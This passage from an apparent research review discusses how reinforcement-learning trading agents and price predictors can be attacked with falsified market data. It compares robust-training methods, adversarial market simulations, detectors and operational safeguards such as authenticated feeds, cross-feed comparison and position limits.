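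Certifying an agent's individual actions does not certify its total profit. If an attacker could cause any of three actions at each of 20 steps, a full check would cover about 3.5 billion possible sequences, and Zhang and colleagues call such a search impractical for typical tasks. A trading backtest should be easier to check, because the recorded prices don't depend on the agent's orders. The stock agent's account depends only on whether it holds a share and when it bought it. A program could work backwards from the last minute, much as EarnHFT does to find the best attainable values, but assume the worst action an attacker could cause at each minute. A 390-minute session has only about 76,000 combinations of current minute and purchase time. The calculation would have to allow for false bars still in the agent's input window, but it would tell the owner the worst-case loss in money.

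### Robust learning since 2020

Zhang and colleagues gave no explicit method for finding the best agent against the strongest attacker. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) approached this problem by alternately training the agent and a learned attacker.

Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2026), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, consider an attacker who wants the agent to behave in a particular way, whether or not this lowers its reward. In a market, this could be a trader who wants an agent to buy when he sells. The attacker trains a second agent to feed the victim false observations, treating the victim as part of the second agent's environment. This second agent learns from demonstrations of the desired behavior instead of a reward. The method doesn't need the victim's weights, but it was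 competitive with attacks that use them, even when the attacker could see the victim's observations but not its actions. However, the attacker has to try out false observations on the victim during training, which would be slow and conspicuous in a live market.

One defense penalizes the agent for changing its action when the observation changes. The penalty is largest at the start of an episode and declines afterwards. Its designers derived a limit on the attacker's success that depends most on the early steps. Compared with an equal penalty at every step, the declining penalty improved performance on the agent's original task by 28.2 percent, with comparable protection. It's unclear how this would apply to a crypto agent that trades around the clock, because its task has no natural beginning.

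Yamabe and colleagues argue that defenses built around the victim's reward do little against such attackers. An action certificate doesn't have this weakness, because if no change within ε can alter the action, the attacker's purpose doesn't matter.

All these methods depend on how heavily training weights the penalty. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) adjusts the weight automatically during training instead of fixing it in advance. That would save a trading firm some trial and error, though the firm would still have to decide how much robustness to require. The paper's penalty compares the action probabilities of the normal and the attacked agent, so it would need adapting for a greedy DQN, which has no such probabilities.

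No published study has tested any of these methods on trading. Zhang and colleagues used Atari games and simulated robots, Yamabe and colleagues used simulated robots and a grid world, and Andam and colleagues used continuous control tasks. Adversarial training usually requires a lot of computing power, according to a survey by Wu and colleagues, but that computation happens before the agent starts trading. Once trained, a robust network chooses its actions as quickly as an ordinary one of the same size, so delay would not be an obstacle.

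### Training for a harsher market

The financial papers mostly aim instead for acceptable returns when the market changes. Their adversaries change the market itself, and the agent still receives accurate data about it.

Xia and colleagues train a trading agent against an adversary that can change only macroeconomic indicators, such as interest rates and inflation. A generator network, trained on real data, turns the altered indicators into synthetic prices and volumes. The parameter ε limits how far the indicators can move from their published values. The agent doesn't see the altered indicators and uses a separate network to estimate the hidden state of the market. Each side trains against an average of the other's past behavior, which stabilizes learning. Xia and colleagues report higher profits with lower risk than nine other methods on nine exchange-traded funds, and better results in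 extreme events such as the COVID pandemic.

Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, deal with the agent's own effect on prices, which historical data don't contain. Their adversary may change the probabilities of the next market states. Earlier methods limit such changes symmetrically, so if they allow a buy order to push the price up, they must also allow it to push the price down by as much. An agent that prepares for both may become needlessly cautious. Ma and Huang instead allow changes u that satisfy

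Σₙ ‖u − uₙ‖ ≤ β,

where u lists the changes in the probabilities and adds up to zero. The points uₙ represent plausible effects of a trade, and β sets how far the adversary may depart from them. With two points and ordinary distance, this set is an ellipse, which can stretch in the direction in which a purchase really moves the price. With a single point at zero, it is the older symmetric set.

Under certain conditions, a formula gives the worst case in such a set, so training doesn't need a separate search for it at every step. In simulations with price impact, the method achieved higher Sharpe ratios than a standard intraday strategy and earlier learning methods, and it continued to perform well as trading volume grew. Ma and Huang acknowledge that the set may still contain changes worse than any the agent would cause, which would make the agent too cautious.

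The market maker in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* faces an adversary that chooses six settings at the start of each episode: the price drift, the usual rate of incoming orders, the depth of the book, how strongly one trade sets off others, how fast these bursts fade, and how far each trade moves the price. The table compares four ways of training in a standard market and in a harsh one with strong drift, few orders and a large price impact. "Worst tenth" is the average over the worst 10 percent of outcomes.

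| Training | Standard: average wealth | Standard: worst tenth | Harsh: average wealth | Harsh: worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed market | 14.98 | 3.89 | 5.11 | −4.94 |
| Random markets | 20.94 | 9.37 | 9.17 | −1.42 |
| Adversary with three settings | 19.75 | 8.17 | 13.16 | 4.47 |
| Adversary with six settings, agent with memory | 27.00 | 14.63 | 20.06 | 10.72 |

Compared with training on random markets, training against the three-setting adversary reduced the agent's wealth by 6 percent in the standard market and raised it by 43 percent in the harsh one, which is roughly the expected tradeoff. The last row combines a stronger adversary with an LSTM, which lets the agent use its recent history. No agent with an LSTM trained on random markets, so the apparent improvement without a tradeoff can't be attributed to the adversary alone. The agent trained only on the standard market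 did worst even there, which suggests that it hadn't learned its task well. Some of the other agents' advantage over it may therefore have little to do with robustness.

This market maker observes only its own inventory and the time, so falsifying prices or the order book could not change its input. Its results therefore don't show how an agent that reads prices would perform under such an attack.

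The agent in *Robust Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2023) comes closest to a DQN trading agent. A network trained with an actor-critic method sets its prices, and a DQN decides whether to quote them. The adversary can change the drift, the arrival of orders and the distribution of volume in the order book. Allowing the agent to stop quoting improved its returns, its Sharpe ratio or both, even though in some cases the trained agent still quoted 99.9 percent of the time, well above the 90 percent that the London Stock Exchange requires of registered market makers.

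### Detectors and retraining for price predictors

Nehemya and colleagues tested two defenses against their universal perturbation, which made three price-predicting networks forecast a rise in over 90 percent of cases. They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the defender knew the exact perturbation and that the attacker could not adapt to the defense.

Nehemya and colleagues first trained two detectors on price windows, a tenth of which contained the perturbation. One compared each window with the most similar training examples and failed to detect the attack. The other, a neural network, caught more of the altered windows but raised so many false alarms that the researchers call it unreliable. Both got worse over the following weeks, so a trader would have to keep retraining them. The researchers suggest that a detector must be able to recognize normal market behavior,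 which is nearly as hard as predicting the market.

False alarms would be an even greater problem in practice, because attacks are surely rarer than one window in ten. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of altered windows and wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine ones. If one window in a thousand is altered, the detector would flag about 125 genuine windows for every altered one it caught. An agent that stopped trading at each alarm would lose about 39 minutes of a 390-minute session.

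The other defense was adversarial retraining, in which the predictors learn from perturbed windows labelled with the correct outcome. When such windows made up 40 percent of the retraining data, the predictors forecast a rise for about 70 percent of attacked windows, down from over 90 percent. Accuracy on unaltered data fell from almost 70 percent to just under 60.

Retraining roughly halved both the attacker's influence and the predictors' usefulness. Measured against the roughly 50 percent of rises predicted without an attack, the attack's effect fell from more than 40 percentage points to about 20. The networks' advantage over a coin toss fell from almost 20 points to just under 10.

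Nehemya and colleagues say that any accuracy above 50 percent can support a profitable strategy, so they go too far in concluding that the retrained model is no more useful than guessing and that the method doesn't suit trading. Whether the model makes money depends on trading costs. Suppose the price moves 0.1 percent up or down in each period and a round trip costs 0.03 percent. At 68 percent accuracy, the average trade earns 0.036 percent before costs and 0.006 percent after them. At 59 percent, it earns 0.018 percent before costs and loses 0.012 percent after them. A trader with very low costs could still accept the lower accuracy in return for the defense. However, an attacker could compute a new perturbation for the retrained network, and the test doesn't show how well the network would resist it.

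A DQN agent might fare differently because it can wait when its advantage is small, whereas these networks had to predict the direction of every window.

### Checks and limits outside the network

A trader can also protect an agent without retraining it. Nehemya and colleagues recommend comparing data from several brokers but did not test this. Nobody appears to have tested any of the following measures on a DQN trading agent, so the assessments are based on how the attacks work.

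| Measure | What it stops or limits | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated feed | Changes made after the sender signs the data | Delays, a dishonest sender, malware, real orders | Very little delay |
| Comparison across feeds | False or late data on one feed | Changes within the tolerance, real orders | Fees, waiting for the slower feed |
| Indicators computed from prices | Inputs that contradict the price | A false price | Almost none |
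| Stale-data check | Late bars | Punctual false bars, forced pauses | Missed trades |
| Position and trading limits | The size of the loss from any attack | Repeated small losses | Smaller profits |

The protection an authenticated feed provides depends on who signs the data. If the exchange, rather than the broker, signed every bar, the trader's program could also detect changes made by the broker. Checking a signature takes well under a millisecond on an ordinary computer, which is negligible for an agent that decides once a minute but perhaps too long for the fastest firms.

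A program with two price feeds can detect a disagreement but can't identify which feed is wrong, whereas a program with three can use the middle value. Suppose two honest feeds report closes of 200.40 and 200.42 and an attacker changes the third to 200.51. The agent receives 200.42, so the attacker has moved the price by at most two cents instead of eleven. Two cents is 0.01 percent of the price, the smallest change that Faghan and colleagues tried on the stock agent, so this defense may not protect a very close decision. The trader also has to pay for three subscriptions, and the program has to wait until two feeds agree or all three have arrived. Nehemya and colleagues expect some traders to risk an attack rather than pay for the extra data. They point out that regulators could compare many brokers' data afterwards, when speed doesn't matter.

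Computing the indicators from the prices takes so little work that there is little reason not to do it. It would prevent the contradictory inputs used against the bitcoin agent, unless the attacker broke into the program, but it would not stop an attacker who altered the closing price.

A stale-data check compares each bar's timestamp with the current time and rejects bars that arrive too late. A strict limit of, say, two seconds would catch short delays but might also stop the agent in a busy market, when data arrive slowly and prices move most. The check also lets an attacker who can delay the data stop the agent from trading whenever they like, even when it needs to sell a falling share. The owner has to decide in advance whether the agent keeps or closes its position when a bar is missing. Closing it automatically would let the attacker trigger a sale.

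Position limits are the only measure in the table that also helps against real orders placed to mislead the agent, because they don't depend on recognizing an attack. The bitcoin agent could sell its entire holding of about $71,500 in one hour. A limit of 10 percent of the starting portfolio per hour would have restricted a wrong sale to about $8,150, but it would have done the same to a correct sale at the start of a crash. If an agent's profit grows in proportion to its position, halving the permitted position halves both the profit and the possible loss.

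A limit on the number of trades caps the commissions an attacker can make the agent pay. At a commission of 0.1 percent per trade, a limit of five round trips a day keeps the daily cost to at most 1 percent of the share's price, however often an attacker changes the agent's decisions. But once the agent has used up its trades, it may be unable to leave a bad position, so the limit should apply to purchases and always permit a sale. If the trading program triggers stop-losses from the same price feed that the agent reads, a false low price can set them off. A stop-loss held at the exchange responds to actual trades, although an attacker with enough money can still push the real price down to the trigger level.

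None of these limits works well against someone who takes a little at a time. The two Norwegian day traders gained about 5,500 kroner on an average attempt against Timber Hill's program, and no sensible limit on a single position would have stopped them. A limit on losses over several months might have stopped them, but it would also have halted the program if its strategy had stopped working. The owner could not have told which had happened from the account balance alone.
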